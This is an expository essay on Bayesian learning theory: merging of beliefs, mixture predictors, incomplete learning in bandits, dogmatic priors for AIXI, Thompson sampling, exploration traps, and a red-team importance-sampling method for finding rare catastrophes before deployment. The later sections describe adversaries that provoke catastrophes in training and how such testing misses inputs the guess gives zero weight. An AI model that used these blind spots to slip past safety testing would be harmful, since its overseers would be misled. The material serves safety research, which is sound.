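Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, argue that even weak merging is exceptional. They represent a prior as a list of next-step forecasts, one for each possible history, and draw the list at random. They prove that, for any fixed true process, with probability one a learner drawn this way has no chance of weakly merging with it and considers impossible some event that is certain to happen.

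The result is "generic" in the sense that it holds with probability one when the prior is drawn from a distribution over priors. That distribution must meet one of two conditions along every path of observations. Either the forecasts must not concentrate on particular values in the long run, or forecasts far apart on the path must become nearly independent while continuing to vary. In one example, a coin flip sets each forecast at 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the true probabilities also take only these two values, the learner has a 50% chance of being wrong at each step, so it is wrong by 1/3 infinitely often.

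The theorem is a fair objection to the view that Bayes' rule alone produces agreement, but its relevance to a carefully chosen prior is doubtful. In the example, the learner's forecast after 60 heads in 100 tosses is unrelated to its forecast after 61 heads in 101, and nobody would design a learner that way.

In another of their examples, each person in a population is certain of one value for a coin's bias, and these values are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. A person drawn at random has zero probability of being right. But if a learner used that uniform distribution as its prior, its predictions would weakly merge with the truth whatever the coin's bias. The conclusion depends on drawing one dogmatic person rather than averaging over them all, as a cautious learner would.

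Miller and Sanchirico concede that the right notion of randomness is debatable. They mention Freedman's 1966 version, in which every forecast is an independent draw from a uniform distribution, and try to avoid the dispute by covering a much wider range of distributions. They conclude that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on beliefs, preferably based on evidence about how people behave.

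A related dispute concerns topological definitions of "most", which use no probabilities. Gordon Belot used such a definition in 2013 to criticize Bayesian convergence theorems. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied that this standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme beliefs about observed frequencies. In the topological sense, most infinite sequences of coin tosses have no limiting share of heads, although the tosses of any coin with a fixed bias will, with probability one, have such a limit.

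### When a Bayesian mixture is the wrong predictor

Some restriction on the possible environments is unavoidable. Ryabko shows that for any predictor there is a sequence on which it does no better than giving all outcomes equal probability. An adversary can construct this sequence by picking, at each step, the outcome the predictor considers least likely.

In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko proves that for any set of processes containing the true one, some Bayesian mixture of countably many processes from the set achieves the best possible worst-case average loss in the long run. The set can be uncountable and have no structure, so the mixture may well give the true process no weight. His later book extends the result to finite times, proving that for any rival predictor, some mixture loses at most about 8 log n more than the rival over n steps, whichever process in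 the set is true. The proofs don't provide an algorithm for finding the mixture.

The situation changes if the truth may lie outside the set and the learner only aims to do as well as the set's best predictor. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs a set of predictors for which every Bayesian mixture fails at this. The set has one predictor for each sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches 1/3 at a certain rate. Each predictor forecasts like a coin with bias 1/3 as long as the data match its sequence, and after the first mismatch it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

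If the data are one of these sequences, the predictor built around it loses about 0.64 nats per step. A coin with bias 1/3 loses the same amount on all of them. A Bayesian mixture of the set's predictors, however, must divide its prior among uncountably many sequences. The weight left on predictors that match the first n observations typically shrinks as fast as the probability each of them gives those observations. The mixture loses about 0.64 nats per step from each, or about 1.27 in total, which is worse than the 1.10 nats it would lose by giving each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3.

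This example is consistent with the bound relative to any hypothesis, because none of its predictors has positive weight. With a countable set, the learner could give every predictor positive weight and keep its loss within a constant of each predictor's loss. Ryabko concludes that it is better to enlarge the set until it includes the truth, even if no predictor can then do well on every process in it.

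But the set does not always have to include the truth. Take all the processes on which at least one member of the set has an average excess loss that goes to zero. Ryabko proves that if any single predictor achieves this on all of them, then some mixture of the set's members does too. No such predictor exists if, for example, the set contains every stationary process. In the counterexample, no member's average excess loss goes to zero, because the data are fully determined and even the best predictor in the set predicts them as if they were tosses of a biased coin.

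## Is the assumption enough for a learner that acts?

A grain of truth is not enough for a learner that acts. Such a learner sees only the results of its own choices, so the true hypothesis can keep a positive weight forever without the learner collecting the evidence that would raise that weight. With a grain of truth, some ways of choosing actions do lead to good long-run performance, but they rely on experimenting, which is a problem when an experiment can cause permanent damage.

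### An arm that the learner never tries

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The learner assigns a prior weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that B's average reward is 0.4, and a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it is 0.9. The learner's expected reward from B is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, so a learner that maximizes its immediate expected reward picks A.

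Both hypotheses predict the same payment from A, so seeing that payment doesn't change their weights. At the next step the learner repeats the calculation, gets 0.45 again and picks A again. If B pays 0.9 on average, the learner loses 0.4 per step, or 400 over 1,000 steps, and never finds out. Its forecasts of A's payments are still perfect, so every guarantee for prediction holds.

A higher prior weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. This learner prefers B whenever the good hypothesis has a weight above 0.2. If the weight starts at 0.25, the learner tries B, but a payment of 0 on the first try cuts the weight to about 0.05, and the learner returns to A permanently. If B is the better arm, this happens 10% of the time. Another 9% of the time, the first try pays 1 and the second pays 0, which also brings the weight below 0.2. So when B is better, at least 19% of such learners try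 it and then abandon it permanently.

### Incomplete learning

A learner does better if it looks further ahead. Suppose for simplicity that a single try would reveal which kind of arm B is. Trying B lowers expected reward by 0.05 now but brings a 10% chance of gaining 0.4 at every later step, so it is worthwhile if at least two more steps follow.

But even a learner that plans its experiments optimally may stop experimenting too soon. Economists studied this problem using a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces the question to *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974). Rothschild's seller picks from a finite set of prices and maximizes discounted profit, in which later profits count for less. He showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain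 to learn the truth about demand eventually. Andrew McLennan extended the result to a continuous range of prices in 1984 and called this failure to learn "incomplete learning".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that shows why it can be optimal to stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The learner gives a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second action always gives 0, and a small positive weight to every possible i. Each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the weight of the "always 0" hypothesis rises to 102/103. Another try then has an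 expected average reward of at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5 from the first action. If the second action in fact starts to give 1 at step 1,000, from then on the learner will get half the reward it could have had, although it gave the truth a positive weight from the beginning.

Learning can also stop while the learner is still very unsure. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller with two hypotheses about demand. The probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is 0.78 under the first hypothesis and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both hypotheses give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller learns nothing from whether the customer buys. A seller who gives the second hypothesis a weight of 2/3 and maximizes immediate profit will charge 1. The weight then stays at 2/3 forever, and the seller loses 8% of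 the attainable revenue if the first hypothesis is true and 6% if the second is. Prices can also drift toward such an uninformative price from other starting beliefs.

The remedy is to avoid uninformative choices. If the seller only charges prices at which the two sale probabilities differ by at least a fixed margin, its beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues use this to design two variants of the short-sighted policy. With either variant, the total expected loss relative to a seller who knows the demand stays below a constant, however many customers arrive.

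### Dogmatic priors

The examples so far involve short lists of hypotheses, but the problem can also occur with a very broad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average future reward, with later rewards given less weight.

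For any computable policy, however bad, and any such mixture ξ, Leike and Hutter construct an extra environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever, which they call hell. They then build a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the old mixture by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

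With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. While it follows the policy, the hell environment and the old mixture make identical forecasts, so no observation changes that 99%. The expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099, because even a perfect outcome under the old mixture gets only about 1% of the weight. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield an average reward above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

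The new prior still gives every computable environment positive weight, 1/200 of what it had before. For a learner that only predicts, the change adds at most ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, to the bound on its total excess loss. But the same change can make an agent pull the wrong arm for its whole lifetime. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

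There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at predicting bits, because the possibility of a future hell doesn't affect its choices. This short-sightedness is harmless when the feedback doesn't depend on the agent's choice, but it caused the failure in the two-arm example. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where every state remains reachable from every other, if they look further and further ahead over time.

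Leike and Hutter's result with dogmatic priors refutes the claim that positive weight on every computable environment is enough for good action. It is weaker evidence about how often a reasonable prior would cause trouble. One could object that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the priors they construct are unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior, and they report that an earlier attempt to derive one mathematically failed.

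### Thompson sampling with a grain of truth

Meulemans and colleagues point out that adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, can alleviate AIXI's problem. A learner using Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. In the two-arm example, the learner has a 0.1 probability of drawing the hypothesis that favours B, so it first tries B after ten steps on average.

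Suppose B is really the better arm. With probability 0.9, the first try pays 1 and the true hypothesis's weight rises to 0.2. Otherwise the weight falls to 1/55. The average wait until the next try is then 5 steps in the first case and 55 in the second, which average to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 steps, as before. Liu and Li (2015) prove in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that this holds generally: under the true hypothesis, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never changes. The weight therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. So a learner that starts with a grain of truth is likely to keep a fair chance of acting on it at every step.

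Gopalan, Mannor and Mansour (2013), in *Thompson Sampling for Complex Online Problems*, turn a grain of truth into a bound on mistakes, and they use the phrase as the name of one of their assumptions. The prior must cover finitely many hypotheses and give the true one positive probability. In addition, there must be finitely many actions and observations and a single best action. Every hypothesis must also give every observation a probability between Γ and 1 − Γ, for some fixed Γ above zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of times the learner picks a suboptimal action in T steps is at most

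B + C · log T

once T is large enough, where B does not depend on T.

The true hypothesis keeps at least a constant share of the learner's beliefs, so the learner plays the best action at a constant rate. Any rival hypothesis that wrongly predicts the results of that action loses weight exponentially fast. The remaining rivals correctly predict the results of the best action but imply that another action is better. Playing the best action gives no evidence against them, so the learner has to rule them out by playing actions whose results they predict wrongly.

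In the two-arm example, this happens if B's true average reward is 0.4. Arm A would have to give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, because the theorem excludes deterministic rewards. Each play of B gives on average 0.75 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that its average reward is 0.9. By step T the learner has played B roughly ln(T)/0.75 times, or about 9 times in the first 1,000 steps and 18 times in the first million. Each play lowers expected reward by 0.1, so the learner loses little reward by experimenting.

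The constant C depends on how much one action reveals about the others. A learner that chooses 10 of 20 arms at each step has 184,756 possible choices, but if it sees the reward from each chosen arm, the bound grows only with the 10 arms outside the best set.

The conditions are more restrictive than they look for rare catastrophes. The clinic's list of hypotheses violates them because "the drug never kills" gives a death zero probability. Gopalan and colleagues leave continuous priors for future work, although they believe the main ideas carry over. The theorem also counts all mistakes equally, so it is of little use if a single play of a bad arm can kill.

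### The cost of a small prior weight

The constant B does not specify how much the learner loses when the true hypothesis has a small prior weight p. Liu and Li show that with two arms and two hypotheses, the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling after T steps is of order √(T/p), as long as no single observation can shift the odds between the hypotheses by more than a fixed factor. When p is close to 1, the order improves to √((1 − p)T).

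For T = 10,000, the table compares this with the prediction bound from the same prior weight. The regret figures omit a constant factor, so only their growth is meaningful.

| Prior weight of the truth | Bound on excess log loss, ln(1/p) | Order of worst-case regret, √(T/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 3,162 |

Each extra factor of ten in the prior weight adds 2.3 nats to the prediction bound but multiplies the regret by about three.

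Liu and Li construct a hard problem to show that Thompson sampling cannot do better in the worst case. One arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under its rival, where Δ = 1/√(8pT). With p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, Δ is about 0.035.

As long as the truth's weight stays near 1%, the learner plays the better arm only about 100 times in 10,000 steps. The gap is so small that each of these plays gives about 0.01 nats of evidence, or 1 nat in total, but it takes 4.6 nats to bring odds of 99 to 1 against the truth to even. So the learner typically plays the worse arm most of the time, and if it played only that arm, its regret would be about 354. The proven lower bound is √(T/p) divided by about 238, which is 4.2 here. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows as p shrinks, but its constant is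 too small to show that the loss is large in practice.

The regret of Thompson sampling looks much better when averaged over the prior. Bubeck and Liu (2013) prove in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that this average never exceeds 14√(nK) for K arms and n steps, whatever the prior. This does not contradict Liu and Li, because the average weights each possible world by its prior probability. A large loss in a world with a prior probability of 1% adds little to the average, but a learner in that world still incurs the full loss.

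Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, an algorithm that treats each hypothesis as an expert and follows the experts in proportion to their weights. EXP4's regret is of order KTγ + ln(1/p)/γ, where γ is a tuning parameter. If γ is tuned to benefit from a good prior as much as Thompson sampling does, the regret under a bad prior is again about √(T/p), up to a logarithmic factor. Setting γ = 1/√T instead gives a regret of order √T · (K + ln(1/p)), which depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm. The high regret under a small prior weight thus seems to come from relying heavily on the prior, and a learner can avoid much of it by giving up some of the benefit of a good prior.

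Positive weight on hypotheses near the truth also helps a learner less in choosing actions than in making predictions, unless nearby hypotheses have similar rewards. Liu and Li note that with uncountably many hypotheses and no such structure, the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling grows linearly with time for most true hypotheses.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

In a bandit problem, today's choice doesn't affect the arms' rewards tomorrow. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops this restriction. The learner gives positive weight to each of countably many hypotheses, one of which is true. What happens next may depend on the whole past, and the learner may see only part of the environment.

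This version of Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis and follows its optimal policy for an effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all the discounted reward, before drawing again. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, a horizon that covers 99% of the total is 459 steps long. A learner that redrew its hypothesis at every step might never complete a plan that pays off only after many consecutive correct actions.

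Leike and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the optimal value and the learner's value goes to zero. The proof uses the grain of truth to show that the true environment's posterior weight does not vanish. The posterior eventually settles, and the hypotheses that keep a noticeable weight must then agree about the consequences of what the learner does. Since the learner sometimes follows the optimal policy of each of these hypotheses, they must also agree about what each of those policies would earn. Let μ be the truth and ρ the hypothesis that the learner draws. Then

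value of μ's best policy in μ ≈ its value in ρ ≤ value of ρ's best policy in ρ ≈ its value in μ.

So the learner's policy is nearly optimal in the true environment. Drawing hypotheses at random can also free an agent from a dogmatic prior. If the agent is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, it still draws some other hypothesis about 1% of the time and may deviate. If it does, a single positive reward afterwards refutes the hell hypothesis.

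The guarantee has three limitations. It gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that rates are probably impossible for such large sets of hypotheses. Serious lapses become increasingly unlikely at any given late step, but they could still keep recurring. Most importantly, the guarantee compares the learner with the best policy from its current position, whatever the learner did to get there.

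Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives 0 forever, and the first pull is final. A learner that thinks each arrangement equally likely has a 50% chance of receiving no reward. Even if it pulls the wrong lever, it counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can earn more than 0 after that pull. Regret includes the loss because it is measured from the start. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues must also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes and that the discounting meets some minor conditions.

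### Traps

Cohen and colleagues show that without recoverability, requiring an agent to become optimal eventually is dangerous. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the optimal value with probability one in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true environment, they prove that for any event, such an agent will almost surely either bring it about or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

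The assumption is that there is no heaven, meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum of 1. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, but the agent tries some course of action in it only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give maximal reward forever if the agent tried that course of action once more. The agent can't distinguish this environment from the true one without that try, so it behaves the same way in both. Its value in the environment with the heaven would then fall short of the optimum again and again, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recurring situation that it can recognize.

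Some of those courses of action may be deadly. If each attempt carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of one in 1,000 per attempt, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.005%. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, and say that Thompson sampling also leads to destruction or incapacity.

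The assumption rules out cases where an agent is justified in no longer exploring because it already has nearly everything it could want. This is plausible for most environments, and Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even where the assumption fails. The word "incapacitated" is more questionable. In the theorem, destruction counts as inaccessible if the agent has no recurring opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If engineers halved the risk after every attempt, the agent could survive forever with its other abilities intact, yet it would still count as incapacitated under the theorem. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself.

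The theorem also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. A designer could exclude the environments in which a deadly-looking action leads to heaven, but would have to know enough to be sure that the true environment is not among them. A broader set of hypotheses is more likely to contain the truth, but guaranteeing eventual optimality over a broader set forces the agent to take more risks. AIXI has a broad prior but no such guarantee, so it is not forced to take these risks and may stop exploring when the expected benefit no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable, and they propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor.

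## How can a learner find rare catastrophes by sampling from its guess of where they lie?

A learner can find rare catastrophes by testing its options mostly on the inputs where it expects trouble, then correcting for testing those inputs too often. It has to do this in a simulator or another setting where a catastrophe does no harm. The risk form of the grain-of-truth assumption limits how large the corrections can get. A rough guess at where the danger lies can then save a great many trials, but the method misses any dangerous input to which the guess gives zero probability.

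### Christiano's model and red teams

The idea grew out of a framework in Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of its observations and actions. During training, an oracle, such as a quality analyst who reads the transcripts, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, even a made-up one. In a real episode there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

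If the designers could make unlimited queries to the oracle, training would be simple. Before each real episode, they would search all possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe. They would add the transcript of that episode to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again, until they found no more catastrophes. Christiano notes that this process ends if the agent is a competent learner, but the search takes exponential time.

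Christiano therefore suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the environment and earns reward by provoking catastrophes. The real episode starts once the adversary has failed in a fixed number of games. A red team is a group of people, or a powerful AI system, that plays this adversary. Christiano sees serious problems with the approach and doesn't think it can work on its own. Daniel Ziegler later used Christiano's division of the alignment problem in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) to explain the purpose of a classifier that filters a generator's outputs.

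An adversary's failure to find a catastrophe is reassuring only if the adversary would probably have found one if one existed. Christiano's framework doesn't give a number of failed attempts that would be enough. The bandit model gives such a number by treating the red team as a probability distribution over inputs and assuming that it contains a grain of truth.

### The bandit model

Ryan Carey posted *Online Learning 2*, which describes Jessica Taylor's idea, on 29 October 2016, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2016), a site that mirrors the forum's posts. The model has a finite set of inputs and K arms. On input x, arm i earns a reward R(x, i) between 0 and b, and has a risk C(x, i) between 0 and 1 of causing a catastrophe. Its payoff is

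M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ.

If b = 1 and the risk tolerance τ is one in a million, the penalty for a catastrophe that is certain to happen is a million units of reward. The penalty for a one-in-a-million risk is one unit, which is the maximum reward an arm can give on a single input.

The learner first explores in a phase where catastrophes do no harm, because the trials are simulated or overseers only evaluate what the arm would have done. At each step it picks an arm, draws inputs and observes a reward and a risk. It then settles on one arm for deployment, where inputs come from p. The aim is to choose, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose average payoff is less than ε below the best arm's.

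Let r be an arm's overall risk, which is the average of C(x) when x comes from p. The arm's risk distribution is then

q(x) = p(x) · C(x) / r.

For the clinic's patients with the gene variant, q is 0.1% × 90% / 0.1%, or 0.9. Each arm has its own q, and the learner needs a separate guess q̂ for each.

### Reweighting the draws

A learner can estimate r by drawing inputs from p and averaging their risks, but this is slow when the danger is concentrated on a few inputs. The clinic would see a patient with the gene variant only once in 1,000 draws.

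Importance sampling draws inputs from q̂ instead. Each time the learner draws an input x, it records

p(x) · C(x) / q̂(x).

The factor p/q̂ corrects for how much more or less often x comes up in the trials than it will in deployment. To average the recorded values, we multiply each by its probability of being drawn, q̂(x), and add them up. The q̂'s cancel, leaving the sum of p(x) · C(x), which is r. The clinic's inaccurate guess therefore gives the right answer on average:

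| Patients | Chance of a draw (q̂) | Risk (C) | Correction (p/q̂) | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a rare gene variant | 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| With kidney disease | 40% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.025% |
| All others | 50% | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The average is 0.1 × 0.9% + 0.4 × 0.025%, or 0.1%, as it should be.

The recorded value equals r · q(x)/q̂(x) by the definition of q, where r is the true overall risk. If the guess is perfect, the ratio is always 1, so every draw gives exactly r and the variance is zero. A single trial would be enough, but a learner with a perfect guess would already know almost everything about the risk. If the guess contains only a grain of truth, q/q̂ is at most a, so no recorded value exceeds a · r. In the clinic, a is 9, and the largest recorded value is 9 times the average.

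Suppose the clinic wants a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the true rate. It needs about 81,000 draws from p but only about 710 from q̂.

A recorded value is guaranteed to be at most a times the overall risk only if the learner observes the risk itself, for example from a simulator that reports a probability. If the clinic could see only whether a simulated patient dies, a death among the kidney patients would give a recorded value of 0.25, which is 250 times the overall risk. The average would still be right, but single draws could be far more misleading.

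### Why the penalty has a cap

The learner divides each recorded value by τ to get a penalty in units of reward. For the new drug, the average penalty is 1,000 and the largest is 9,000. With a = 100, an arm that always causes a catastrophe could produce a penalty of 100 million in a single trial. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so if the range of penalties is ten times as wide, the standard guarantee needs a hundred times as many trials.

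But the learner doesn't have to know how bad a bad arm is. Once it knows that an arm's penalty outweighs any reward the arm could earn, it can drop the arm. Taylor's idea is therefore to cap the penalty at a(ε + b). The learner draws one input x from p and another input x′ from q̂, and uses the capped payoff

S = R(x) − min( a(ε + b), p(x′) · C(x′) / (q̂(x′) · τ) ).

This payoff lies between −a(ε + b) and b, however small τ is. The cap cannot make a terrible arm look acceptable. To see why, let m = r/τ be an arm's true average penalty. There are two cases.

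1. If m is at most ε + b, no single penalty exceeds a · m, which is at most a(ε + b). The cap never applies, and the arm's average payoff is the same in the capped problem as in the real one.
2. If m is greater than ε + b, imagine shrinking all of the arm's penalties by the factor (ε + b)/m. Their average is then exactly ε + b, and none of them exceeds a(ε + b). The capped penalties are at least as large as these shrunken ones on every input, so their average is at least ε + b. Since the arm earns at most b, its average capped payoff is at most −ε.

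The model also assumes that at least one arm has no risk on any input. That arm never incurs a penalty or earns less than 0, so the best average capped payoff is at least 0. An arm of the second kind is therefore at least ε below the best, so a learner that chooses an arm less than ε below the best cannot have chosen one of the second kind. For the clinic's new drug, with a = 9, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cap is 9.9. Half of the draws reach it, so the average capped penalty is 4.95, which is well below the true figure of 1,000 but far more than any reward could offset.

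Carey proves the same result by rewriting the average over q̂ as an average over q. His theorem also requires ε to be less than 1/τ, but his proof never uses this condition.

### From the capped problem to the real one

The theorem establishes only that the chosen arm has the same average payoff in both problems. Carey states the stronger result that the arm is also near-optimal in the real problem, but leaves out the last step of the proof. The cap could make the truly best arm look worse than it is, which would lower the standard for near-optimality.

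This can't happen, because a cap on penalties can only raise an arm's payoff. If j is the chosen arm, then

best real payoff ≤ best capped payoff < capped payoff of j + ε = real payoff of j + ε.

The first inequality holds because the truly best arm does at least as well with the cap as without it. The second holds because j is less than ε below the best in the capped problem. The final equality is Carey's theorem. So j is less than ε below the best in the real problem too.

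The proof also shows that the chosen arm's overall risk is less than τ(ε + b). With τ at one in a million, ε = 0.1 and b = 1, that is 1.1 in a million per input. These guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ, and if the search fails, the learner may deploy a very dangerous arm. But reducing δ from 5% to one in a million requires only 4.6 times as many trials.

### How many trials the guess saves

To choose among the arms, Carey uses Median Elimination, an algorithm from a 2002 paper by Eyal Even-Dar, Shie Mannor and Yishay Mansour. It tests all remaining arms equally often, discards the worse half and repeats with more trials per arm. Ignoring constant factors, it needs

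K · (payoff range)² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

trials. Take ten arms, b = 1, τ = 10⁻⁶, a = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. When the learner draws only from p and uses the real payoff, the range is b + 1/τ, or about a million, and the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁵ trials. In the capped problem the range is b + a(ε + b), or 111, and the formula gives about 4 × 10⁷.

The second number is about 80 million times smaller. Carey gives the improvement as a(ε + b)/(b + 1/τ), which is about 1/9,000 here. That is roughly the ratio of the two payoff ranges, but the number of trials depends on the square of the range, so the ratio has to be squared.

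The quality of the guess matters just as much. With a = 10, about 4 × 10⁵ trials are enough, but with a = 1,000 the learner needs about 4 × 10⁹. Sampling from the guess loses its advantage over sampling from p when a reaches about 900,000.

The number of arms could be a more serious obstacle. The formula is proportional to K, the number of arms, because a trial of one arm gives no information about the others. If the arms are a million different settings of a program, the capped problem needs about 4 × 10¹² trials, and the learner needs a million guesses that each contain a grain of truth.

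### The exchange in the comments

Christiano, who wrote the post on red teams, questioned in the comments whether the method was worth its complexity. It seemed to him that the learner could reach a similar conclusion by repeatedly testing each arm on draws from q̂. He also expected the number of trials to grow in proportion to a, not a², because the target probability of catastrophe is zero.

His simple test works and needs few trials. If an arm has any risk, all the weight of q is on the inputs where it is risky, so each draw from q̂ lands on one of them with probability at least 1/a. With a = 100, the chance that 299 draws all miss these inputs is below 5%. A learner that rejects an arm at the first sign of risk needs roughly 3,000 trials to test ten arms, and about as many again to compare the rewards of the arms that pass.

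According to Carey's comment, Taylor replied that the quadratic dependence on *a* is "almost certainly unnecessary" and that they hadn't tried hard to reduce it. She suggested that, because good arms have a low average penalty, one might be able to show that the estimates are subgaussian (large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve of a certain width) and then apply an algorithm designed for such estimates.

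The low average does help, but a subgaussian bound is probably the wrong way to show it. A penalty that equals the cap with probability 1/a and is otherwise zero is so skewed that a subgaussian bound improves on a² only by a logarithmic factor. But its variance is at most a(ε + b)², which is proportional to a. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance to bound the error of an average, so it gives the linear dependence that Christiano expected.

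Taylor thought the main gain was in the number of trials. Testing an arm repeatedly on ordinary inputs would take a number that depends on 1/τ, and her method replaces 1/τ with a. Christiano replied that he had meant draws from q̂ all along. Taylor, who evidently also wrote the last comment, said there that her method is meant to achieve a specific trade-off between catastrophes and reward, while his test is meant to achieve zero risk. She agreed that the two coincide when τ is zero.

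The difference matters if the best arm has a tiny risk. Suppose one arm earns 0.9 with an overall risk of one in ten million, and a riskless arm earns 0.3. The first arm's average penalty is 0.1, so its net payoff is 0.8. Christiano's test would reject the first arm and lose 0.5 per input, while the capped method would choose it.

Better analysis also helps a learner that has no guess. The table shows the results of three kinds of analysis on draws from p and from q̂, using the same numbers as before and ignoring constant factors.

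| Method | Trials with draws from p | Trials with draws from q̂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from the payoff range, as in *Online Learning 2* | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁷ | 80 million |
| Bound from the variance | 3 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁵ | 9,000 |
| Rejecting arms at the first sign of risk | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10³ | 9,000 |

The factor of 80 million overstates the value of the guess, because much of it comes from a crude bound that requires more trials when the payoff has a wide range, as the real payoff does. In a like-for-like comparison, the guess reduces the number of trials by a factor of about 9,000, which happens to be the factor that Carey gave. Rejecting arms based on ordinary draws from p takes slightly fewer trials than the published bound for draws from q̂, although it doesn't find the best trade-off. A factor of 9,000 is still large, and it grows as τ shrinks.

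### Knowing p and a

The learner can measure rewards with only a supply of typical inputs, but to compute the correction p/q̂ it needs to know the probability of each input it draws. Estimating that probability may be feasible for a few groups of patients, but it is hard for images or conversations.

Errors in p bias the estimated risk. If the clinic believes that the gene variant is ten times rarer than it is, its estimate settles at 0.019% instead of 0.1%, and more trials don't correct it. Carey acknowledges that p may be hard to know, but the estimate needs some such factor, because otherwise an extremely unlikely input would count as much as a common one. In Christiano's framework, the oracle judges how plausible the inputs are, since it should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent's observations were plausible.

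The constant a is harder to justify, because it is the largest value of q/q̂ and q is unknown. An overestimate only adds trials, but an underestimate can lead the learner to choose a catastrophic arm. Suppose an arm earns 1 on every input but always causes a catastrophe on one input, which makes up 1% of deployment. Its true average penalty is 10,000. If q̂ gives that input a probability of one in 1,000, the correct a is 1,000. A learner that assumes a = 100 sets the cap at 110 and draws the input once in 1,000 trials, so the average capped penalty is 0.11. The arm appears to earn 0.89, so the learner prefers it to a riskless arm that earns 0.5. With the correct a, the cap is 1,100 and the average capped penalty is 1.1, so the arm appears to earn −0.1, which is less than any riskless arm earns.

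The learner could discover this mistake if it also recorded the uncapped penalties. About once in 1,000 trials it would see a penalty of 10 million, which contradicts a = 100 because it is 1,000 times the average.

### When the guess gives a dangerous input zero probability

If q̂ is zero on that input, the learner never draws it, so every recorded penalty is zero and the arm appears to earn 1 without risk. A million more trials would give the same result and make the learner more confident. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the guess contains a grain of truth, but the learner can't tell from its trials that the assumption fails.

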